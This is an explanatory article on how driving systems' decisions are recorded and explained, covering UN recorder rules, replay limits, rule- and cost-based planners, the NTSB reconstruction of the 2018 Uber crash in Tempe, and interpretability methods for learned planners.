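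End-to-end systems remain on the negotiators' agenda. In October 2026 Japan proposed a three-step approach to them. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the paper lists limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding root causes after accidents. In January Japan had proposed additional data elements for a second phase of the recorder rules, which the working group scheduled for discussion in October.

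The UN rules do not appear to require a record of the planner's candidate trajectories or their scores, since neither GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the provisions nor Chen and Hynd's account of the recorder mentions them. Chen and Hynd do want the data to reveal inconsistencies between the system's intended and actual behaviour, which requires some record of the plan it chose but not of the plans it rejected. At the crosswalk, a DSSAD could therefore show that the car slowed before it had detected anyone, but it could not be relied on to show that the hidden-area rule was the reason or that the planner had evaluated a trajectory that stopped the car.

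Only a collision triggers the detailed recording, so near misses are also lost. If no scooter had been following, our car would have stopped just short of the pedestrian and saved no detailed record. The European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, which is the gap to an object divided by the closing speed. Our car was travelling at about 7 metres a second when it began to brake hard. If the pedestrian was 4.5 metres ahead, the time to collision was about 0.65 seconds, and a threshold of one second would have triggered the recording.

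Such a trigger can fire late or not at all if it relies on the car's own perception. It could not have fired before 3.1 seconds, when the software first detected her. If the software had never detected her and the car had missed her by luck, it would not have fired, although engineers would learn more from that event than from almost any other. In March 2026, negotiators were still asking for clarity on what counts as a near miss and what recording one would add to safety.

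According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, authorities must also be able to retrieve DSSAD data through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are on the vehicle or elsewhere. An investigator would not need the manufacturer's private software to open the file.

### What a trace costs to store

CLEPA, the European association of parts makers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that retaining excessive or non-essential data would raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle designs and create compliance bottlenecks. Whether it is right about storage depends on which data is kept.

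A car with eight 2-megapixel cameras running at 30 frames a second captures 8 × 2,000,000 × 30 pixels every second. A common image format that stores full brightness but reduced colour uses 1.5 bytes per pixel, so the cameras produce 720 megabytes (MB) a second. If the planner compares 100 candidate trajectories ten times a second, with 64 points per trajectory and three 4-byte numbers per point, it produces 100 × 64 × 3 × 4 × 10 bytes, or 0.77 MB, a second. The table uses similar assumptions for the other intermediate results.

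| Data | Assumptions | MB per second | GB per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images, uncompressed | Eight 2-megapixel cameras, 30 frames a second, 1.5 bytes a pixel | 720 | 2,592 |
| Predictions | 100 objects with three possible paths each, in the same format as the trajectories | 2.30 | 8.3 |
| Candidate trajectories | 100 trajectories of 64 points, three 4-byte numbers each, 10 times a second | 0.77 | 2.8 |
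| Detected objects | 100 objects, twenty 4-byte numbers each, 10 times a second | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| Scores | Ten 4-byte scores for each candidate trajectory, 10 times a second | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The last four rows add up to about 3.2 MB a second, less than half a percent of the camera data. Recording a thousand yes-or-no rule checks ten times a second takes 1.25 kilobytes a second. Overrides, remote instructions and version identifiers need even less, because they rarely change.

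Comparing the planner's intermediate results with uncompressed video exaggerates the difference in size, since few companies would keep raw images for long. If compression shrank the video a hundredfold, the cameras would produce 7.2 MB a second, only about twice as much as the intermediate results. But the intermediate results would still need little storage. For the fourteen seconds around a trigger, they take up 45 MB, compared with 10 GB for raw images or about 100 MB for compressed ones.

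A fleet of a thousand cars, each driving ten hours a day, would generate about 115 terabytes of intermediate results daily, so CLEPA's concern would be partly justified if a rule required permanent storage of complete drives. A recorder can avoid this by overwriting its oldest data after a few days and permanently saving only the periods around triggers. Storage is then a reason to limit video and other raw sensor data, but not a good reason to discard detections, predictions, candidate trajectories, scores, rule checks, overrides, remote instructions or versions. CLEPA's other two objections may be stronger, since planners differ so much that a common format for their options would be hard to write.

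Unlike other intermediate results, the values inside a neural network don't need to be recorded. If a learned planner computed ten million internal values of two bytes each, ten times a second, saving them all would take 200 MB a second. Keeping the inputs and one copy of the trained weights takes much less storage, and the internal values can be recomputed from them when needed. This works only if the software produces the same values when it is rerun on the same inputs.

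### Replay and its limits

Engineers use "replay" for two procedures. One plays back the recorded messages, so an engineer can see the detections and trajectories that the vehicle computed on the road. The other feeds the recorded sensor data into the software, which computes the detections and trajectories again. Playback needs a full log but no new computation. Rerunning the software can fill gaps in the log and makes counterfactual tests possible.

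To rerun the crosswalk event, the engineer installs the archived software, weights and map, restores the software's state from before the event, and supplies the sensor data in the original order. The new output should match the log, with a first detection at 3.1 seconds and hard braking at 3.2 seconds. It often does not match exactly, even though the program and data are the same.

Timing is one reason a rerun can differ from the original drive. The modules of a driving system run at the same time, and each usually works with the newest message available when it starts. Suppose that on the road the planner began a cycle two milliseconds before the detector reported the pedestrian. The planner did not account for her until the next cycle, a tenth of a second later. On an office computer, the detector may finish slightly earlier, so the planner includes her in the first cycle and the rerun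 brakes sooner than the car did.

Parallel arithmetic can also make a rerun differ from the original drive. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order of an addition can change the sum. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice leaves the number unchanged. Adding the two ones first gives 16,777,218. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and some programs add the units' results in the order they finish, which varies from run to run. The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when a score is close to a threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, a detector that gave 0.5001 on the road and 0.4999 in the rerun would list the pedestrian one frame later in the rerun.

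Messages can also get lost. An overloaded computer may drop a camera frame before it reaches the detector, while the recorder saves its own copy. The rerun then uses an image that the detector never received on the road. The recorder can also lose a frame that the detector used. Lossy video compression can make the rerun differ too, because it changes the pixels, which can change the scores.

Developers can remove much of this variation. They can log which messages each module used in each cycle and impose the same schedule on the rerun. They can also choose arithmetic routines that always add in the same order, though these may be slower. If a planner generates its candidates at random, the log must include the seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. An end-to-end system has fewer messages between modules to lose or delay, so its runs may be easier to reproduce.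 But when a rerun does differ, engineers have fewer intermediate results to help them find where.

Intermediate results are worth logging even when software could in principle recompute them. An engineer can compare them with the results of a rerun and see, for example, that the two match up to the detector's score but differ at the planner. The engineer can then test the planner alone by feeding it the recorded detections. Without the logged results, nobody could tell whether a rerun that brakes at the right moment does so for the same reason the vehicle did.

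Even a perfectly reproducible rerun has a limit, because the recording does not change when the car behaves differently. If an engineer lowers the detection threshold to 0.3, the software lists the pedestrian from the start and the planner brakes earlier. But the recorded images come from a car that kept moving towards her, so they soon show the street from places the braking car would not have reached. To follow the new course of events, the engineer needs a simulator that generates new images and models how the pedestrian and the scooter rider would have reacted. The result then depends on the simulator's assumptions as well as the vehicle's software.

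## How is a decision traced in a planner built from explicit rules and costs?

Rerunning a recorded drive can show what a planner would choose, but explaining the choice also requires the reasons for it. In an explicit planner, programmers wrote those reasons into the code as costs and rules, so an engineer can follow step by step how the planner used them to compare its options.

A cost-based planner first generates candidate trajectories, for example by combining several target speeds with several positions in the lane. For each candidate, it calculates a cost for each thing the programmers want to avoid, such as risk, discomfort and delay. It multiplies each cost by a weight, which sets how much that cost matters relative to the others, and adds up the results. It then chooses the candidate with the lowest total.

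Each cost has to turn something physical into a number. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026), which applies explicit rules to a learned planner, gives one way to do this. The software divides the size of a breach by the rule's scale and roughly squares the result. For collisions the scale is half a metre, so a breach of a quarter of a metre has a cost of about 0.25 and a breach of one metre has a cost of about 4. The software calculates these values for each tenth of a second and each road user before it combines them. If it also logs them separately, an engineer can see which road user raised a trajectory's cost, and when.

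### The crosswalk in numbers

When our car begins to slow from 40 to 25 km/h, the detector has not listed the pedestrian, so the whole risk cost comes from the hidden area beside the van, where somebody might step out. We give the planner only three candidates to keep the arithmetic short. The costs in the table are invented and already include the weights.

| Candidate | Risk | Discomfort | Delay | Total |
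|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Slow | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Stop | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

Subtracting one row from another gives a contrastive explanation. Compared with keeping its speed, slowing reduces the car's risk by 2.6 and adds 0.7 in discomfort and delay. If a passenger asks why the car did not stop, the answer comes from comparing stopping with slowing. Stopping would have reduced risk by another 0.3 but added 1.5 in discomfort and delay.

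The table also shows how wrong the risk estimates could have been without changing the decision. Suppose every risk estimate were multiplied by *k*. Keeping speed would then have a cost of 3.0*k*, and slowing would have a cost of 0.4*k* + 0.7. These are equal when *k* is about 0.27, so the car would keep its speed if the estimates were below about 27% of their values in the table. A similar calculation shows that it would stop if they were more than five times as high. Between those two points, the car would still slow down.

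The engineer can run a counterfactual test in seconds. If the engineer deletes the hidden area, the risk costs drop to zero and the planner keeps its speed. For the test to work, the log must record where each cost came from, because an entry that reads only "risk 3.0" could refer to either a hidden area or a detected person.

The planner makes a long series of decisions that a passenger experiences as one. If it runs ten times a second, it compares its candidates 32 times in the 3.2 seconds between the first slowdown and the hard braking. An engineer looks for the cycle in which the planner first chose a different candidate, and then for the cost that changed just before it.

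### States and ranked rules

Some explicit planners use a finite-state machine, which puts the car in one of several defined states, such as lane-keeping, turning or yielding. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes how each state can restrict the car's manoeuvres. The trace of a state machine lists the states and the conditions that triggered each change, for instance "lane-keeping to yielding at 3.2 s, person on crosswalk".

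Many planners combine the two methods. A state machine or similar component selects the manoeuvre, and a second component works out the exact trajectory. The first component can therefore rule out an option before its cost is calculated. If a passenger asks why the car did not drive round the van, the reason may be that the car's current state did not allow it to leave the lane, in which case the log contains no cost for that option. According to the survey, rule-based planners fell out of favour because they were rigid, but they remain relevant because people can read their rules.

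Rules can also conflict, so a planner needs a way to decide which one to break. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed ranking rules instead of weighing them, a method they developed at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. Each rule scores a possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse breaches. A 45 km/h speed limit, for example, might measure how long the car drives above 45, so that a car forced to speed would do so as briefly as possible. A rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

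When a rulebook ranks all its rules in a single order, the planner compares two trajectories on the highest rule first and moves down the list only if they tie. In one of the paper's examples, a car cannot stop in time for an obstacle but could avoid it by crossing a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses. In another example, an oncoming vehicle occupies the other lane. If the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault above avoiding those caused by others, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

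Each choice can be explained briefly by naming the highest rule on which the trajectories differ. The second explanation is uncomfortable because it makes explicit that the car chose the collision in which it would not be at fault. A weighted sum could contain the same preference without anyone noticing.

Ranking would change the result at our crosswalk. If risk came first, the car would stop, since 0.1 is the lowest risk in the table and no amount of delay could outweigh the difference. To make the car slow down instead, the designers could treat any risk up to 0.5 as compliant. Slowing and stopping would then tie on risk, and slowing would win on comfort. But they would have to defend the 0.5 threshold, just as they would have had to defend the weights.

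A rulebook can also leave some pairs of rules unranked. Censi and colleagues give an example in which neither staying in the lane nor keeping clear of an obstacle has priority. The rulebook then does not settle whether the car should squeeze past the obstacle or leave the lane to give it more room. If the car squeezes past, the trace has to show what broke the tie, because the rules did not require that choice. Censi and colleagues describe a process in which developers add priorities until no such gaps remain.

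Uncertainty makes the explanation harder to put into words. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) considers a car 25 metres from a group of pedestrians on the pavement. It assigns probabilities to four scenarios, the most likely of which has a probability of 0.98. The best trajectory may depend on the other three, which have a combined probability of 0.02, so a faithful explanation may have to cite a very unlikely scenario.

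The reason a car breaks a rule may also lie in an earlier planning cycle. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. The car complies with every rule within its planning horizon, the short period ahead that it plans for. By the time the sign comes within that horizon, the car has no room to move back to the right. A trace of that cycle would show that the planner had no lawful option left. To find out why, the engineer has to go back to a cycle when the car could still have returned to its lane but nothing in the planner's rules gave it a reason to.

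### A formula for safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns the legal idea of reasonable care into formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. They argued that systems developed from data lack transparency, and that if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, "we need to know the reason". RSS starts from five common-sense rules:

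- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not take the right of way if others have not given it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the minimum safe distance *d* between two vehicles travelling in the same direction is:

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear vehicle and *u* is the speed of the front one. The formula assumes that the front vehicle suddenly brakes at a rate *B*. The rear vehicle takes a time *t* to respond, during which it may accelerate at a rate *a*, and then brakes at a rate *b*. The first two terms give the distance the rear vehicle covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front vehicle covers while it brakes. If the result is negative, the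 minimum distance is zero.

We can use the formula to judge the scooter rider who hit our car. Suppose both were travelling at 7 metres a second, and that the rider's response time was 1 second, the rider's acceleration 2 m/s², the rider's braking 4 m/s² and the car's hardest braking 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 7 + 1 + 10.1 − 3.1, or about 15 metres. The car stopped in 1.2 seconds, so it braked at about 5.8 m/s² on average, within the 8 m/s² that the formula allows for. If the rider was 7 metres behind, less than half the safe distance, then the rider was responsible under this rule.

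When the distance becomes unsafe, RSS also requires the rear vehicle to brake at a rate of at least *b* once the response time is over, and to continue until the distance is safe again. The trace of this decision consists of two speeds, a distance, four parameters and the time at which the distance became too short, and anyone with those numbers can repeat the calculation.

The parameters are harder to defend. With a response time of half a second, the safe distance in our example falls to about 8.7 metres, so a rider following at 10 metres, who would be at fault under the original value, would be blameless. The rule also depends on an assumed limit to how hard the vehicle in front can brake. Without that limit, every driver would have to treat the vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set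 these values, because the values determine what road users may assume about one another.

Formulas also make proofs possible. The Mobileye paper proves that a car that follows the rule will not hit the car in front if the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that RSS prevents collisions in the direction of travel. Such proofs assume that the measured distances and speeds are correct, so they do not rule out a collision when the sensors fail to detect something on the road ahead.

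### Turning a trace into sentences

A passenger needs a sentence rather than the table of costs that suits an engineer. The simplest way to write one is to find the largest difference between two rows of the table and insert its source into a template. At our crosswalk, this would produce "Slowing because a van blocks the view".

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a more flexible system that finds causes by simulating alternatives. CEMA rolls the scene back to a moment before the action and runs 100 simulations from there. Other road users behave differently from one run to the next, and CEMA records whether the car still takes the same action.

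CEMA looks for two kinds of reason in these runs. To find the purpose of an action, it compares the runs that include the action with those that don't, using the planner's criteria, such as travel time, acceleration and collisions. To find outside causes, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the action from what the vehicles did, and ranks each factor by its weight in the model. A grammar program then puts the top results into English.

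In one test, a vehicle cut in front of the autonomous car and slowed down, and the car changed lanes. CEMA's explanation was that changing lanes would shorten the trip. Its answers to further questions were that the other vehicle would be slower than the car and that it would slow down to turn right.

In our crosswalk example, suppose the van stays where it is in 60 of the 100 runs and drives away in the other 40. If the car slows in 57 of the runs where the van stays and in only 2 of the runs where it leaves, the van will rank high as a cause. The pedestrian will not appear in the explanation, because the simulation starts from what the car had detected.

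CEMA's answers agreed with expert explanations in all four driving scenarios the researchers tested, including versions with many more vehicles. The experts had developed the planner, and some had also worked on CEMA, so they knew the system well but were not independent. In a separate study, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as the best ones written by other participants, which is evidence only that the explanations were plausible.

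The method also has practical limits. The researchers coded each question by hand and chose in advance which features could count as causes, such as a vehicle being slower than the car. CEMA needs a model that can simulate the scene realistically. In these tests it used the planner's own model, which avoids explaining one system with a different one.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) lets a language model query the simulator, for example about what would happen if a certain vehicle were removed. This made the explanations more accurate for every language model tested, but they can still go beyond what the simulations support. One model's explanation was that a car had changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid another vehicle. Removing that vehicle can show that it was necessary for the lane change, but not that it was the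 only reason.

An explanation could also cite traffic law if software can read the law. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) expresses road rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can process, and detects when simulated vehicles break them. Its planned work includes better ways to represent exceptions and priorities between rules, which are often the subject of disputes.

Companies make bolder claims. Larkin (2026), in *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving*, describes a system from Ignite by Forvia Hella and Oxford Semantic Technologies that turns traffic laws into machine-readable rules and continuously checks a vehicle's behaviour against them. The article says this can provide "deterministic evidence" of why the vehicle made each decision.

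Checking a car's behaviour against the law can show that an action was legal, but not why the car took it. If slowing and stopping were both legal at our crosswalk, the law cannot explain why the car slowed instead of stopping. A traffic rule is part of the cause only if it influences the planner. The 2025 survey describes a system that retrieves the relevant traffic rules and removes any manoeuvre that would break them. If the planner would otherwise have chosen the removed manoeuvre, the rule changed what the car did.

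### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she crossed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

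| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
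| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Warning sound and plan to slow gradually |

The software detected the woman walking across the road 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. The trace shows why it did not. The software predicted an object's path partly from its class. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an object in the class "other" as stationary. It also used the object's earlier positions, but it discarded them whenever the classification changed, so after each change it had no record of her movement across the road.

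Even when a classification lasted long enough for the software to build up a new history, the software still predicted the wrong path for Herzberg, because it projected vehicles and bicycles along the lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

The delay before braking came from a separate rule. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so the software suppressed braking for one second after it recognised an emergency. The operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the software gave no warning when the delay began. The car travelled almost 19 metres in that second.

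After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. It could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and the braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking, but only 1.2 seconds remained when it detected the emergency. Since it could no longer avoid the crash within these limits, it sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, with the car travelling at 39 miles an hour (63 km/h).

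The trace explains why the software did not brake, but that is only part of why Herzberg died. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking system while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

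Some of the rules in Uber's software made sense individually. Bicycles usually follow the lane, and false alarms can be dangerous. Uber's designers had apparently not foreseen how the rules would combine when the software kept changing its classification of someone crossing the road. They had less excuse for overlooking the possibility that someone would cross there. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk of people crossing outside crosswalks.

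Uber's engineers had access to all these rules before the crash, but a trace shows an interaction between rules only after it has happened. Engineers need simulations or formal queries of the decision code to find a dangerous combination earlier.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. The company reported that this version classified Herzberg correctly at a distance of about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun to brake more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests that the new software was better, but it doesn't show which change mattered most, because the new version kept the tracking history, allowed for jaywalking, no longer delayed braking and included other changes. Isolating the effect of discarding the tracking history would take a counterfactual test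 on the old software.

### Weights and perception

A clear trace can still lead back to a number that nobody has justified. Suppose the planner at our crosswalk multiplied a 1% chance of a collision by a weight of 300 to get a risk cost of 3.0 for keeping its speed. If the engineers had chosen a weight of 80 instead, keeping speed would have cost 0.80 and slowing about 0.81, so the car would have driven on at 40 km/h, with an equally complete trace and an equally faithful explanation.

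The trace needs to store the risk estimate and its weight separately, because a low risk cost can mean either that the software estimated little danger or that its designers gave danger little weight. Engineers who work on prediction should answer for the estimate. The weight depends on how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a given risk to a pedestrian, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. Censi and colleagues suggest that national regulations, based on public discussion, should ideally set the priorities between rules, much as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters of RSS.

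Explicit planners can also contain numbers that nobody chose directly. Censi and colleagues recommend learning some values from driving data, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle, so that cars can adapt to local habits. Their safety rules stay at the top of the ranking, which limits the harm a badly learned value can do. But if someone asks why the car left 80 centimetres instead of a metre, an engineer can say only that drivers in the data did so, and would have to examine the data to say more.

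The larger gap in the trace is in perception. *Towards Explainability in Modular Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2022) discusses how to make perception, planning and control explainable as separate modules, but readable rules make only planning explainable. Uber's records show that the classification changed from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle". The rules explain what followed from each change, but not why it occurred. In our crosswalk example, no rule in the planner explains why the detector gave a woman in a dark coat such a low score.

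## Can engineers say why a learned planner chose an action?

With an explicit planner, engineers can point to a written reason for everything except what the perception software detects. If a neural network also does the planning, they have no written reason for the choice of trajectory either. They still know a great deal about the network, because they chose what it learned from and how to judge its performance.

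Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small planner whose training is fully documented. It learned from 250,000 samples of Waymo's public driving data. It takes one front-camera image, the car's motion over the last four seconds and a route instruction (left, right or straight on), and generates 50 candidate trajectories. A scoring network estimates each candidate's average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points of the candidate and the path the human driver took. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest estimate. On validation recordings, its choices were 1.40 metres from the human path on average.

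Suppose a planner of this kind drives our car at the crosswalk with the delivery van, and estimates an error of 0.8 metres for slowing, 1.3 for stopping and 1.9 for keeping speed. With an explicit planner, an engineer could see how much of each difference came from risk, discomfort or delay. This planner gives only one number per candidate action, an estimate of how far that action departs from human driving. The car slowed because the planner estimated that slowing was closest to what a human driver would have done, but the same explanation applies to every other decision it makes.

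The test result doesn't show why the planner chose an action either, because a planner could have an average error of 1.40 metres whether it slows for pedestrians or for vans.

### Imitating a driver for the wrong reason

A network can learn to imitate a driver by using a cue that accompanies the driver's actions but does not cause them. Researchers call this causal confusion. A standard example is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on video that includes the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on, which matches the human's braking almost perfectly. When the network is driving, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it gives the network no cue to begin braking.

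The car's own recent motion can mislead a network in the same way. If a driver changes speed noticeably in only 2 of every 100 video frames, a network that just continues the current motion will be nearly right in the other 98. Gagvani and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which past motion alone was enough to score well in open-loop tests, where a network predicts what to do at each moment of a recorded drive but never controls the car. Open-loop tests hide the problem because the recorded motion comes from a competent human driver. Once the human has begun to brake for a pedestrian, the network can predict braking from the falling speed, but a network controlling the car would have to start braking without that cue.

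To limit this shortcut, Gagvani and colleagues fed the car's motion and the route instruction into their network at only one point, where the network has to combine them with information from the image. They then ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with three route instructions and two motion histories, and measured what made its internal features vary. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation, and the image in combination with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. About two thirds came from the route instruction and the car's motion alone.

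The planner does use the image, but the experiment cannot show whether the planner uses it enough. A route instruction should have a large effect, and many of the instructions in the test would not have suited the road in the picture. The percentages are also averages over thousands of scenes, so they cannot show whether the image affected any particular slowdown.

The parked van at our crosswalk is another misleading cue for the network. Human drivers slow down beside one because it may hide someone, but a network trained on their driving could learn to slow for vans themselves. It would then pass this van at a sensible speed but drive too fast past a hedge that hid the pavement just as well. To predict that failure, an engineer has to find out whether the network responds to the van or to the blocked view.

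### Heatmaps and attribution scores

Engineers can start by asking which part of the image mattered. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network to steer from camera images. The network divided each image into 200 cells and gave each cell an attention weight, which set how much that cell contributed to the steering. A heatmap of the weights shows which parts of the image the network drew on.

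Kim and Canny found that such maps also highlight places that have no effect on the steering prediction. For example, their network attended to trees and bushes in areas where road signs often stand, because it had to check those areas for signs. They therefore added a causal filter, which grouped the highlighted areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and ran the network again. If the prediction got no worse, the filter removed that blob from the map.

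The filter is a counterfactual test, and it made the maps simpler and more accurate. But a black patch is unlike anything on a real road, so the network may react to the patch itself. Blacking out one blob at a time also misses causes that can substitute for each other, such as the left and right lane markings.

A more basic objection, from Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) in *Driving the Wrong Way*, is that methods of this kind identify where a network focuses but not what it has learned to represent. Our pedestrian is standing at the van's front corner, so a single highlighted area would probably cover both. The heatmap would look the same whether the car slowed for her, for the van or for the hidden pavement.

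Attribution methods instead give each input a score. SHAP, a widely used method, is based on the Shapley value from game theory. In principle, the software adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each input changes the output when added. This average leaves out some information, as two hypothetical planners show.

| Inputs present | Planner A slows by | Planner B slows by |
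|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 km/h | 0 km/h |
| Van only | 15 km/h | 7.5 km/h |
| Pedestrian only | 15 km/h | 7.5 km/h |
| Both | 15 km/h | 15 km/h |

In planner A, whichever input is added first slows the car by 15 km/h and the second has no further effect, so each averages 7.5 km/h. In planner B, each input slows the car by 7.5 km/h in either order. The scores are identical, but without the pedestrian, planner A would slow the car as much as before and planner B only half as much. The scores do at least show that both inputs contributed to planner A's slowing, whereas removing them one at a time would suggest that neither did.

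Exact scores also take a lot of computation. Twenty inputs have about a million possible combinations, and an image has far more than twenty pixels, so practical tools rely on samples and approximations. The engineer must also choose what to put in place of a missing input, and the scores depend on that choice.

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) regard attribution methods in general as correlational, because removing a feature can change a prediction without establishing that the feature was responsible for it. This seems a little harsh, since rerunning a network without one of its inputs is an experiment on that network, and Rountree and colleagues use Shapley values in their own evaluation. The problem is more that attribution methods reduce many experiments to one number per input.

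### Editing the scene

Engineers can now use image-editing software to change a scene without blacking anything out. In Gagvani and colleagues' experiments, an object detector listed what was in the picture. A vision-language model used the list to generate a realistic editing instruction, such as adding pedestrians only where there was a crosswalk, and an image model made the edit. The researchers kept the car's past motion and the route instruction the same, so only the picture differed.

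Turning a green traffic light red changed the planner's chosen trajectory from driving on to a full stop. Inserting a stop sign in another scene shortened the trajectory. Such edits are the closest equivalent, for an end-to-end planner, to deleting an object from an explicit planner's list.

A careless edit can give the wrong answer, and Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect edits may distort their results. At our crosswalk, software that erases the pedestrian may also redraw the edge of the van or lighten the shadow beneath it. As a control, the engineer could erase something irrelevant, such as a litter bin, and see how far the trajectory moves. If it moves as much as it did when the pedestrian was erased, the test has not shown that the planner was responding to the pedestrian.

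The engineer should edit the frames just before the planner first changed its choice. If the engineer instead edits an image from half a second after the car began to slow, the planner still receives four seconds of past motion that ends with a falling speed, and it may continue to slow for that reason alone. The pedestrian would then seem irrelevant even if she had caused the slowdown.

Even a clean result doesn't show whether the network responded to the woman as a person or only to a dark upright shape next to a vehicle. Replacing her with a dark sack of the same size would help distinguish the two. But each edit tests one possible explanation, and the engineer has to think of that explanation first.

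### Reading the network's internal features

Newer research looks inside the network for the concepts it uses. This is hard because a single number in a network usually responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's internal values as a longer list in which only a few entries are above zero at any time. The second network must also be able to rebuild the original values from that list. Ideally, each entry, or feature, then stands for one recognisable thing.

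Gagvani and colleagues applied an autoencoder to the 384 numbers that their planner computes just before it generates and scores trajectories. Many of the resulting features fell into four groups that tended to be active together. One group was active on left turns, one on right turns, one when the car was driving straight at speed, and one when it was driving straight slowly or standing still. The most active group matched the route instruction in 98.3% of scenes. Because the instruction was one of the planner's inputs, this shows only that the network retains the instruction until this late stage and that the autoencoder can find it there.

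In a second experiment, which bears more directly on explanation, the researchers measured how much each feature changed when they edited a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian into the scene. They also raised each feature by hand and measured how much harder the planner braked. If a feature represented "red light" and the planner used it that way, the feature should rise when a red light is added, and raising it by hand should increase braking. The two measurements agreed in direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other.

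Gagvani and colleagues describe this agreement as consistently positive but moderate. It is weak evidence for explaining a particular stop, because what a feature responds to is a poor guide to what it does. An engineer who saw a "pedestrian" feature become active at our crosswalk could not assume that it had slowed the car. Raising or lowering the feature in that scene and rerunning the planner would show its effect better than its label does.

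Motzkus and Bernhard's method includes this kind of intervention. They study planners that give each candidate trajectory separate scores for qualities such as avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and making progress, and they place the autoencoder immediately before the scoring. A quick approximation first picks out the features that seem to affect a given score. For each of the most promising features, the software then replaces the feature's value with its average over the dataset and recalculates the score. The influence of feature *i* is the average size of *f*(*z*) − *f*(*z*′), where *f*(*z*) is the original score and *z*′ is the list of features *z* with feature *i* set to its average.

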